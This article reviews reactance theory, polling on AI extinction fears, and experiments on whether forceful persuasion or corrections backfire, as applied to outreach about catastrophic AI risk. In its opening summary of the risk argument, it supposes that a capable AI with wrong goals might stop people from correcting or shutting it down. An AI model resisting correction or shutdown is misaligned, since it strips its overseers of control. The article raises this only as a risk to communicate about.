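# Reactance and listening-first methods in communicating catastrophic AI risk

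## Two styles of outreach and how their effects are measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People warn others about it in two broad ways. In persuasive outreach, the speaker supplies the conclusion and the reasons for it. In elicitive outreach, the speaker asks questions, listens and draws out the other person's own reasons, usually with a goal in mind. Psychologists have studied both styles on other subjects for decades. Reactance theory describes a hazard of the persuasive style, which is that people get angry and counterargue when someone seems to threaten their freedom to choose or think. The best-known elicitive technique is motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps ambivalent people voice their own reasons for change. Researchers have run few experiments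 on outreach about AI risk itself, so many conclusions about it are inferred from studies of health, immigration and other topics.

### The warning and who gives it

The argument starts with AI companies' ambition to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. A capable enough system with the wrong goals might stop people from correcting it or switching it off, and in the worst case everyone dies.

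Researchers inside AI companies now warn publicly of catastrophic risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay on the gap between belief and action, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of deliberately pacing progress, and the heads of rival firms endorsed it. President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think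 artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Campaign groups such as PauseAI organise protests, and others commission polls. Authors appeal directly to readers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Two conversations

Suppose a volunteer at a street stall stops a nurse who has seen headlines about AI risk and doubts them. Using the persuasive style, he might begin, "Researchers inside these companies think there's a real chance AI kills everyone, and they admit they have no plan for controlling it." The nurse says companies always exaggerate what they sell. "Plenty of scientists with nothing to sell agree with them," he answers, "and that's why we need a pause. Will you sign?"

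In the elicitive style, the same volunteer asks her what she made of the headlines. She says they were mostly hype, but her hospital has a new triage program, and it bothers her that nobody on the ward can explain its decisions. "So it's making choices about patients and no one can tell you why," he says. "What would worry you if programs like that ran a lot more than triage?" She says she would want somebody to be able to turn them off. He asks what she would like lawmakers to do about that.

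The volunteer steers the second conversation too. The nurse makes one remark about hype and one about triage, and he follows up on the one that suits him. He also achieves less, because she talks herself into wanting an off switch but never mentions extinction. A listener can only draw out reasons that a person already has or can think of on the spot, and few people have a ready view on superintelligence. The persuasive opening presents the whole claim at once, but it also gives her something to argue against.

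Most real conversations mix the two styles. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a post for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) urges readers to explain their views and why they hold them, which is persuasion. He also suggests describing how their own thinking has changed and how they feel. This is closer to deep canvassing, a doorstep method based on asking nonjudgmental questions and exchanging personal stories.

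The two styles are hard to compare fairly because they differ in more than whether they ask questions. An elicitive conversation usually takes ten minutes of one person's attention, while a persuasive message may be a thirty-second video. If the conversation works better, the reason may be its length or the presence of another person. Only a study that holds both constant can show that asking questions made the difference.

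### Four things a campaign may want

The volunteer may want the nurse to do any of four things: believe that the risk is real, support a policy such as mandatory safety standards, give the issue more weight when she votes, or take action by signing a petition or calling her legislator. The third is a change in salience, which is how important people consider an issue relative to others, not which side they take.

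Belief and support, salience, and action need different measures. Survey questions can measure belief and support. Gallup (2026) measures salience by asking people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country, so an issue counts only if it comes to mind unprompted. Action is best counted directly, since people who say they intend to call a legislator often don't.

Outreach can succeed on one measure without succeeding on the others. In *AI message testing August 2026*, the research firm Engagious (2026) reported that respondents backed six AI policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People can support a kill switch for other reasons. A campaign for such a law may therefore not need to convince people of catastrophic risk, and people who are convinced may still not call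 Congress.

### Where American opinion stands

Most Americans express concern when pollsters ask about AI risk, but the share depends heavily on the question. In 2023, YouGov asked about concern that AI would end the human race. In October 2025, it asked, for Yahoo, how likely AI was to destroy humanity; Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* gives the sample and dates. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of registered voters for The Argument, a magazine. Public First's poll for POLITICO, which SmarterArticles describes, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both came out in September 2026, after the researchers' warnings.

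| Source | When | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
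| POLITICO/Public First, in SmarterArticles | September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Some of that spread comes from when the polls were taken, but differences in wording probably account for more. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can honestly say they are very concerned about it without thinking it likely. Many respondents also seem to have unsettled views. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 14% said both. The two beliefs are barely compatible, and it would be odd for someone who had thought the matter through to hold both.

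Polling trends are more reliable when the question stays the same. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year. In *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, YouGov reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A separate YouGov poll that month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

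More people are uneasy about AI in general than fear losing control of it. In March 2026, an earlier Quinnipiac University release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 80% of 1,397 adults were concerned about AI. The question did not mention extinction. When the September poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

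Public support for regulating AI is already high. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC interviewed on 24–28 September thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. Advocacy groups' polls had similar results. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters picked mandatory safety standards over every alternative, and Future of Life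 Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Those groups wrote their questions with a cause in mind, but the independent polls are enough to show that support is high.

Salience is far lower. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. That leaves only about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI had some other reason, perhaps jobs or data centres.

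Jain's poll came before the September warnings, so the 6% may have grown since, but other issues still led in the autumn. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped voters' priorities. Wiblin wrote in November that the issue had yet to become extremely important to people who already agreed. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, though they gave up nothing by saying so. When asked which party would handle AI better, 16% had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of six other issues.

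Even fewer people take action. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people marched through London in February 2026, in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest yet.

### Reading an experiment

Polls measure opinion at one moment, so researchers need an experiment to learn whether a message or conversation changed anything. A few terms recur in all of these experiments. The numbers below are invented.

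**Random assignment** means that chance decides who gets the message. Suppose 300 of 1,000 adults already worry about AI catastrophe. If people choose whether to watch a warning video, the worried will watch more often, and the video will seem more persuasive than it is. If a coin toss decides, about 150 of the worried will end up in each group, and every other trait will also be split roughly evenly.

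The half that sees no video is the **control group**. Say 40% of each half called the risk real at the start, and a month later the figures are 55% among viewers and 50% in the control group. Without the control group, researchers would credit the video with a gain of 15 points. But opinion rose by 10 points among people who never saw it, perhaps because of the news, so the video's effect is 5 **percentage points**. (Going from 50% to 55% is also a 10 per cent increase, a different way of stating the same change.)

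A **placebo group** gets the same kind of contact on an unrelated subject. Canvassing studies need one because most people don't answer the door. Suppose volunteers visit 1,000 homes to talk about AI, and one person answers at each of 200. If the talk moves those 200 people by 5 points, the average across all 1,000 homes moves by only 1 point, which is hard to distinguish from random noise. Researchers also can't compare the 200 with everyone in a control group, since people who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't. So the volunteers visit another 1,000 homes and talk about recycling with the 200 or so who answer. Researchers can then estimate the 5-point effect by comparing the people who answered in each group.

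**Preregistration** means that researchers publish which outcomes they will test, and how, before they collect data. If a message has no effect and a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm by the usual standard, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Without preregistration, the team could then present a false alarm as its main result. Naming a single outcome in advance keeps the risk at 5%.

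Studies also use different scales, from seven-point ratings to 100-point thermometers. To compare them, researchers often report a **standardised effect**, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average in message group − average in control group) ÷ standard deviation

If worry averages 55 out of 100 in the message group and 50 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 25, then d = 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small.

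The same d can produce a large or small change in percentage points, depending on where opinion starts. If attitudes follow a bell curve and a message shifts everyone by d = 0.2, the share of the public holding a belief would rise from 50% to about 58%. Support for a policy would rise from 86% to 90%. Salience, measured as the share of voters who rank AI among their top two issues, would rise from 6% to about 9%.

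## Reactance: how pressure to agree produces resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm, who introduced reactance theory in 1966, described reactance as a motivation to regain a threatened freedom. If he was right, pressing the nurse to sign a petition could make her less willing to sign it, even if she does not object to its content.

### Brehm's four steps

Reactance begins with a freedom, which is something a person believes they can do, feel or think. In *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on reactance theory, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) write that the person has to know the option exists and feel capable of taking it. In persuasion, the freedom at stake is often freedom of opinion. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* includes the freedom to hold an attitude, to change it, and to avoid committing to any position.

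Next, something removes the freedom, as a ban does, or threatens it, as advice, pressure and argument do. Even a kindness can threaten it if the recipient feels pushed to return the favour.

The threat arouses reactance, and the person then tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way is to do the forbidden thing, which researchers call a boomerang effect. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) gives examples of indirect ways, using a student who resents a message against binge drinking. The student might come to like drinking more, spend time with people who binge, insult whoever wrote the message, deny that bingeing is a problem, or smoke instead. If every attempt fails, people may stop resisting and feel helpless.

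One of the theory's classic cases is a 1972 ban on products containing phosphates in Dade County, Florida. According to *Counterfinality*, a paper on why means with drawbacks can seem more effective, residents smuggled phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties. People in Miami also rated it as better at cleaning clothes than people did in Tampa, where it was still legal. Reactance would explain the higher ratings, but so would experience, because people in Miami had just had to try the substitutes and may have found that they cleaned badly.

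### What makes reactance stronger

Brehm expected more reactance when the freedom matters more to the person and when the threat is more severe. He also thought the share of a person's freedoms under threat would matter, but few researchers have tested that, and their results conflict. An obvious intent to persuade also increases reactance.

A restriction alone may not provoke reactance. In *A surprising lack of consequences when constraining language*, psychologists asked 997 Canadian university students to write short essays about a social group, and forbade some to use ordinary words for it, such as "white" or "overweight". The researchers chose conditions that should provoke resistance, banning words that students normally use and expect to be able to use. Most students complied, some by inventing new terms, and they reported no detectable increase in irritation. One likely reason is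 that the freedom was trivial, since the rule lasted only a few minutes, during a task that earned course credit.

People also differ in how easily they feel pushed. Researchers usually measure how prone someone is to reactance with the Hong scale, which includes items such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me", as quoted in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, Soveri and colleagues found in 2024 that only people highly prone to reactance reacted more strongly to a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory than to one calling it voluntary. Critics say such scales explain little of how people behave and may just measure bad moods.

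*Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that those highly prone to reactance did better with less directive therapists, a large effect (d = 0.79). These patients were already in treatment, though, so the finding may not apply to strangers at a street stall, who are not looking for help.

Political leaning may also affect reactance. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments with environmental appeals in which conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version of the message.

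What happened just before a request may also affect how much reactance it produces. In *The reactive spiral*, some of the 130 participants did a writing task designed to arouse reactance and were then told about a restriction on their choices. When the restriction was large, they reported more anger and a greater sense of threat than people who had done a harmless task first. A listener who has spent the morning being told what to do may therefore react badly to a mild request.

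### How researchers measure it

Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its presumed effects, and Reynolds-Tylus notes that they too often blamed reactance when a message failed. That reasoning is circular, and a message can fail for many other reasons.

James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a direct measure of reactance in 2005. They ran two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, in which participants read either a forceful or a mild message. Participants rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them, from 0 to 4. They also wrote down whatever they had been thinking. Coders set aside the feelings and irrelevant thoughts, then counted the thoughts critical of the message.

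Dillard and Shen used these data to compare four accounts of reactance. It might be only counterarguing, only anger, or both, with each affecting attitudes separately. In the fourth account, anger and counterarguing are so intertwined that they are better treated as two signs of one state. This intertwined model fitted best on both topics, and the two signs contributed about equally. Rains and Turner later tested a fifth account, in which anger produces the counterarguments, but the intertwined model still did better.

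If the model is right, the nurse may be arguing back partly because she is annoyed. The volunteer could then answer every counterargument, and the nurse could still come up with more.

Researchers now usually measure the perceived threat to freedom separately, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", because bad grammar or an ugly font can also irritate a reader. Anger counts as evidence of reactance only if the person also felt pushed. *Pushing Reactance Theory* reports an online experiment on advice with 955 participants, in which a model where perceived threat precedes reactance explained the data better than the alternatives did.

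### How much it costs the speaker

A 2013 meta-analysis by Rains pooled the results of 20 earlier studies with 4,942 participants. Forceful wording increased both the sense of threat and reactance, and the intertwined model again fitted best, as Reynolds-Tylus reports.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) gives newer figures from 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. These are correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Threatening language correlated with reactance at r = 0.20, equivalent to a d of about 0.4 if the groups are equal in size. Persuasion fell as anger rose (r = −0.23) and as negative thoughts rose (r = −0.18). Reactance did not differ between messages that stressed the gains from acting and those that stressed the losses from failing to act.

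Multiplying two correlations gives a rough estimate of how much threatening language reduces persuasion by making people angry. Threatening language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger, and anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. Their product is about −0.05, or a d of −0.1. If half the audience would have agreed with a mild message, about 46% would agree with a forceful one. The true drop may be smaller, because the link between anger and persuasion is only a correlation, and some people will have been angry because they already disagreed. The calculation also leaves out other effects of forceful wording, such as making the request clearer.

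Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found that results varied widely between studies. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that Ma and colleagues found a consistent but weak link between reactance and failed persuasion. They also counted the threatening features in each message, such as "must", exclamation marks and statements that the reader had no choice. Messages with more of these features did not reliably provoke more reactance, so a campaign can't rely on deleting every "must" to prevent it.

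All of this concerns the drawbacks of forceful wording compared with milder wording. Whether a forceful message also leaves people further from its position than no message would is a separate question.

### Wording that raises or lowers reactance

Most experiments on wording compare controlling language with a softer version of the same advice. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu in which college students drank more after a forceful message about alcohol than after a mild one. In 2017, Crano and colleagues showed adolescents anti-drug advertisements. Those who saw the line "It's your health, your body, your brain" reported lower intentions to use cannabis than those who saw "Only complete idiots would do drugs". But the second line is both insulting and controlling, and either quality could explain the difference.

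Offering more than one way to comply also seems to help. Reynolds-Tylus describes an experiment by Shen in which students read messages about skin cancer. Those who could choose between sunscreen and protective clothing felt less threatened than those told only to use sunscreen, especially when the wording was forceful.

An easier technique is to tell people they can refuse. In a typical study, someone asks a stranger for bus fare and adds, "But you are free to accept or refuse." Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found an average effect of 0.44 on a scale very close to d. The effect was larger face to face. But they judged only seven of the studies to be at low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.40. These seven studies are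 therefore compatible with no effect or with one nearly as large as the overall average.

A restoration postscript does the same job at the end of a longer message, with a line such as "The choice is yours." The results are mixed:

- Miller and colleagues (2007) found that a postscript made a message about exercise feel less threatening to college students.
- Bessarabova and colleagues (2017) found that it helped after a forceful message about recycling but made no difference after a mild one.
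- Quick and colleagues (2015) found no benefit in radio advertisements for organ donation. Their postscript was under ten words long, while the earlier ones ran to more than fifty.

Reynolds-Tylus, Smith and Moore showed 598 undergraduates a message urging bystanders to intervene. Some students saw a reminder that they were free to choose before the message, some saw it afterwards, and some saw no reminder. Either reminder made students more willing to intervene, but neither reduced reactance. In an unplanned analysis, the increase appeared only among women. If the reminder works, it may do so for a reason other than reducing reactance, perhaps because it sounds considerate.

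Warning people in advance that a message may feel pushy is even less reliable. Richards and Banas found in 2015 that a forewarning reduced reactance. In a follow-up, Richards and colleagues failed to replicate the result in one experiment, then found in a second that the warning worked only when the message was mild. Forewarning is therefore of little use to a speaker who hopes it will make a blunt message acceptable.

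Stories have a better record, though few studies have tested them. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi showed undergraduates either a television drama or a news-style programme about teenage pregnancy. Viewers of the drama were less likely to think that someone was trying to persuade them, and viewers who saw less persuasive intent felt less reactance. Those who felt less reactance had stronger intentions to practise safer sex, immediately and two weeks later. Gardner and Leshner found that diabetes advice written as a story provoked less anger and fewer counterarguments than plain instruction. If stories work by hiding the intent to persuade, a campaigner who tells one while asking for signatures may lose much of the benefit.

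### A chatbot that tells people what to do

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested three ways for a chatbot to object to someone's plans. The researchers asked 158 people in the United States to imagine situations such as wanting fast food despite having high blood pressure. Participants typed the plan to a chatbot, and a language model wrote the objection. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version suggested an alternative, often acknowledging their right to choose. The third version, called verbal leakage, let disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, as in "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV".

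Participants rated their reactions from 1 to 7 and described how the reply had affected their plans. A coder who didn't know which version each participant had seen judged from these descriptions whether the participant meant to change.

| Chatbot style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Surprise | Persuasiveness | Answers stating an intention to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 11% |
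| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.52 | 3.00 | 22% |

Some reactions to the direct chatbot were clear examples of reactance. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Another wrote, "I don't want a technological parent." The polite chatbot provoked the least anger and sense of threat and was the most persuasive, but several people found it bland, and one said they would probably forget it.

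The direct chatbot was also less persuasive on public matters, such as voting and saving water, than on personal ones, such as diet and sleep (an average of 2.39 versus 2.84). AI policy is a public matter, so this difference may be relevant, although the study was small.

Two things limit the result. Participants were acting out plans that Cox and colleagues had given them, so no real dinner or vote was at stake. The polite replies also often included a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, while the direct replies only gave instructions, so some of the advantage may have come from the reasons. Even the direct chatbot caused little anger on average, scoring well below the scale's midpoint of 4.

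### What the theory implies for warnings about AI

The experiments above concern drinking, exercise, recycling and similar subjects. Applying their results to catastrophic AI risk is an extrapolation, and the effects could be larger or smaller there.

People feel reactance over a freedom only if they feel able to exercise it, and hardly anyone feels able to build a superintelligence, so the demand "Ban superintelligence" should provoke less reactance than one might expect. But people may think the ban is wider than the speaker intends. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot may think the campaign wants to take it away, and an engineer at an AI company may fear losing their job. A person with a sick relative may take the ban to mean that a cure will never come, since freedoms include things people expect to be able to do later. Rules that clearly bind companies and not the listener should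 provoke less resistance. That would be consistent with the high public support for independent safety standards, though people may simply think the standards are a good idea.

"You must act" threatens everyone's freedom to decide what to do and whether to take a side. It could provoke more reactance than the call for a ban, even though the only action requested is a phone call.

A factual claim with no demand attached may not threaten the listener's freedom. If the volunteer says, "Some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone," the nurse can believe it, doubt it or walk away. The claim becomes threatening if it leaves no room for disagreement, and researchers use phrases like "it is impossible to deny" when they want to write a threatening message. It also becomes threatening if the demand is obvious but unspoken, as when the nurse sees the volunteer's clipboard and knows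 he wants a signature.

Take a leaflet that reads:

> AI could kill everyone on Earth, and it is impossible to deny it. We must ban superintelligence. You must call your senator today.

A less threatening version might be:

> AI could kill everyone on Earth. We think the country should ban superintelligence. The ban would not affect the AI tools you use now. If you agree, you could call your senator or sign our petition. It's your decision.

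The claim about extinction and the policy are the same in both versions. The second version presents the ban as the group's opinion, limits its scope, and offers two ways to help. The group can use the sentence about existing tools only if the proposed law would leave those tools alone. The closing reminder has the weakest evidence, but it adds only three words. The second version is also less urgent, and readers may find it as forgettable as some of Cox and colleagues' participants found the polite chatbot. To learn which change mattered, a group would have to test the changes one at a time.

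Reactance can also work in a campaign's favour. Rosenberg and colleagues cite Florida's "Truth" campaign against smoking, which portrayed cigarettes as manipulative so that teenagers could rebel by not smoking. A campaign about AI could point out that a few companies are deciding for everyone without asking. That might direct resentment at the companies, but it may also make the audience quicker to resent the campaign's own demands.

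### Resistance that comes from something else

The nurse's complaint that companies exaggerate sounds like distrust, which gentler wording probably would not have reduced. The volunteer's answer about scientists with nothing to sell at least addressed her complaint. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats threatened freedom, worry about deception, and reluctance to change as three separate motives for resistance.

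Disbelief is also different from reactance. A listener may trust the volunteer completely and still think that software cannot kill anyone. She needs an explanation of how it could, and telling her that the choice is hers would not address her doubt. A frightened listener may accept the claim and change the subject. *Reactions to Threatening Health Messages* (2018), a study of warnings about indoor tanning, lists deliberately trying not to think about the danger as one of people's defences. Someone doing that may look bored or stubborn when they are neither.

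One way to tell reactance from disbelief or distrust is to make the claim without the demand. If the objection goes away, it was probably reactance. If the listener still thinks the claim is false, the problem is more likely disbelief. If she accepts it from a different speaker, the problem is more likely distrust. The signs overlap because people restore a threatened freedom partly by disparaging whoever threatened it. "You only want donations" may be a considered judgment about the group, or it may be a reaction to hearing "you must" too often. A volunteer who hears this could ask the listener what put her off.

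## Whether arguments backfire

A message backfires when it leaves people, on average, further from the position it argues for than they would have been without it. A forceful message can persuade fewer people than a mild one without backfiring, because it may still persuade more people than silence would. If warnings about AI did backfire, volunteers at street stalls would do better not to give them.

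### The weapons experiment

The idea that arguments can backfire dates back to at least 1944, when Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues published a study of a presidential campaign that mentioned "boomerangs" among voters who resented what they read or heard. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime, and each side reported becoming more convinced of its own view.

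Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010) made backfire famous. In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. His words implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. For some students, chosen at random, the story then described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion.

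Among the 97 students who were not conservative, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without it and 64% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people may argue so hard against an unwelcome fact that they finish with more reasons for their old view than they started with.

The study had only 33 conservatives, so that doubling amounts to four or five students. In 2025 the statistician Kristin Sainani re-examined the raw data for a podcast she hosts with Regina Nuzzo. They reported that most of the effect came from ten students who called themselves simply "conservative", five in each group. Their ratings averaged 2.8 without the correction and 4.2 with it. All four "very conservative" students were in the control group, so the study had no data on how such people respond to a correction.

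Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006 with 197 students and slightly different wording, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A correction about tax cuts backfired among conservatives, but one about stem cell research did not backfire among liberals. Backfire appeared in two of their five experiments, each time in one political group.

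Journalists drew a much broader lesson. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) quotes ABC News telling its audience that facts contradicting our beliefs are "either ignored or twisted to support our positions". Nyhan writes that his study never showed that corrections are generally counterproductive, and that later research suggested backfire was "extremely rare in practice".

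### Looking for it again

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter did much of that later research. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reports that they ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people and deliberately chose issues they expected to provoke partisans. None of the 52 corrections backfired. Nyhan and Reifler then joined them to test a correction of a claim Donald Trump had made about crime, and it reduced false beliefs whichever candidate people supported.

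A correction is a narrow kind of message, since it tells people that a particular claim is false. Campaigners about AI more often present evidence and argue for a policy. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested messages closer to that, in three experiments:

- **Gun control.** In June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, 2,122 Americans in a nationally representative sample saw graphs suggesting that gun laws save lives, graphs suggesting the opposite, or nothing. The graphs against gun laws cut support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
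- **Minimum wage.** Online participants watched two short videos. Two videos in favour of a rise increased the wage that opponents preferred by an estimated 60 cents an hour, and the wage that supporters preferred by $1.40. Two videos against a rise lowered them by 70 cents and $1.70.
- **Death penalty.** Participants read updated versions of the 1979 materials. People who read two reports that executions deter crime believed in deterrence about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two reports that executions increase it. The gap was nearly the same among supporters and opponents.

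Of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimated, 23 were in the direction of the information, and the one exception was well within what chance could produce. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the sizes of the last two samples as 1,169 and 686 people and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

Psychologists have also worried about a second kind of backfire, in which repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth familiar, and people later mistake familiarity for truth. If so, a campaigner should never say "AI risk is not just hype". The best-known evidence was an unpublished experiment with a leaflet of myths and facts about flu vaccine. Sainani found an archived draft, in which people who read the leaflet were about as willing to get vaccinated as people who did not (3.2 versus 3.1 out of 9). A 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues reported the effect for a different vaccine, but *Correcting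 vaccine misinformation* repeated that study with better measures and did not find the effect.

Recent reviews agree that backfire is unusual. Porter and Wood (2024), in *Factual corrections*, called it "exceedingly rare" and possibly an artefact of study design. A dispute in 2025 was about how to measure the effect of corrections, not about backfire. Chan and Albarracín had pooled 75 studies of misinformation about science and reported an average effect of d = 0.11, which they could not distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combined how much a correction reduced a false belief with how much of the belief remained, which was counted as a negative. A total of zero therefore meant that corrections removed about as much of the false belief as they left.

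Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the pooling in a reply to their critics, but they agreed that corrections work. A correction by itself had an effect of d = 0.39. They also found signs that researchers leave failed corrections unpublished, so the true figure may be lower.

### How noise can look like backfire

Many reports of backfire rest on a count of people whose answers moved against the message. That count can be large even when the message works on everyone, because people's answers vary when they are asked the same question twice.

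Suppose 1,800 people rate the danger from AI from 0 to 10. Everyone's true opinion is 5, but on any given day each person is equally likely to answer 4, 5 or 6. A random half then see a warning that raises each viewer's true opinion by one point. When everyone answers again a month after the first rating, those who saw the warning answer 5, 6 or 7.

| Group | Second answer lower | Same | Higher | Average change |
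|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message (900 people) | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Warning (900 people) | 100 | 200 | 600 | +1 |

The warning moved all 900 viewers upwards from what they would have answered without it, even though 100 of them answered 6 before it and 5 after. People's answers vary from one time to the next, and a third of the control group, who saw nothing, also gave a lower answer the second time. Without that comparison, the 100 lower answers could be misread as the warning backfiring on one viewer in nine.

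Picking out a subgroup makes the problem worse. The 300 people in the control group who answered 6 at the start look like the most worried. A month later they answer 4, 5 or 6, so their average has fallen to 5 although nothing happened to them. Statisticians call this **regression to the mean**. If those 300 had watched a video that had no effect, a researcher without a control group could conclude that warnings backfire on worried people.

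The control group also has to be randomly assigned. If the people who saw no message had firmer opinions to begin with, their answers would fluctuate less, and the comparison would make the warning look worse than it was.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, found this pattern in real data. They asked people to rate their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, corrected the claims for some of them, and asked again three weeks later. In the first experiment, with 388 people, an average of 12.7% of those who were corrected raised their belief in a claim by two points or more, compared with 24.0% of those who saw no correction. The second experiment, with 532 people, assigned participants at random, which the first had not. Again, none of the claims gained more belief among people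 who were corrected than in the control group.

Claims seemed to backfire most when the control group's answers about them were least consistent. How much people cared about a claim made no detectable difference, which counts against the theory that people double down to defend what matters to them. Only the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made mostly of meat initially looked like a true backfire. Few Americans would probably defend that claim as part of their identity, and the result disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of claims they had tested.

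Asking several questions and averaging the answers reduces this kind of error. In the 2020 review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 37% of single-question measures showed backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions.

Researchers still publish raw counts of backfire. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) defines its backfire rate as the share of answers that moved away from the truth, and reports 39.3% for one style of fact-check and 13.6% for another. The gap between the two styles may be real. But both percentages include people who would have moved that way without reading anything, so neither measures the share of people whom a fact-check pushed away from the truth.

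### Resentment without backfire

Reactance is much more common than backfire. In one experiment in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, about 65% of 1,440 people reported at least some reactance to a set of environmental campaign images. Backfire is hard to find, which suggests that feeling some irritation at a message doesn't always move people away from it.

This is partly because experiments on reactance usually compare forceful wording with mild wording, not with no message. If 50% of people would agree after a mild message, 46% after a forceful one and 42% without any message, the forceful message still raises agreement by 4 points, half as much as the mild one.

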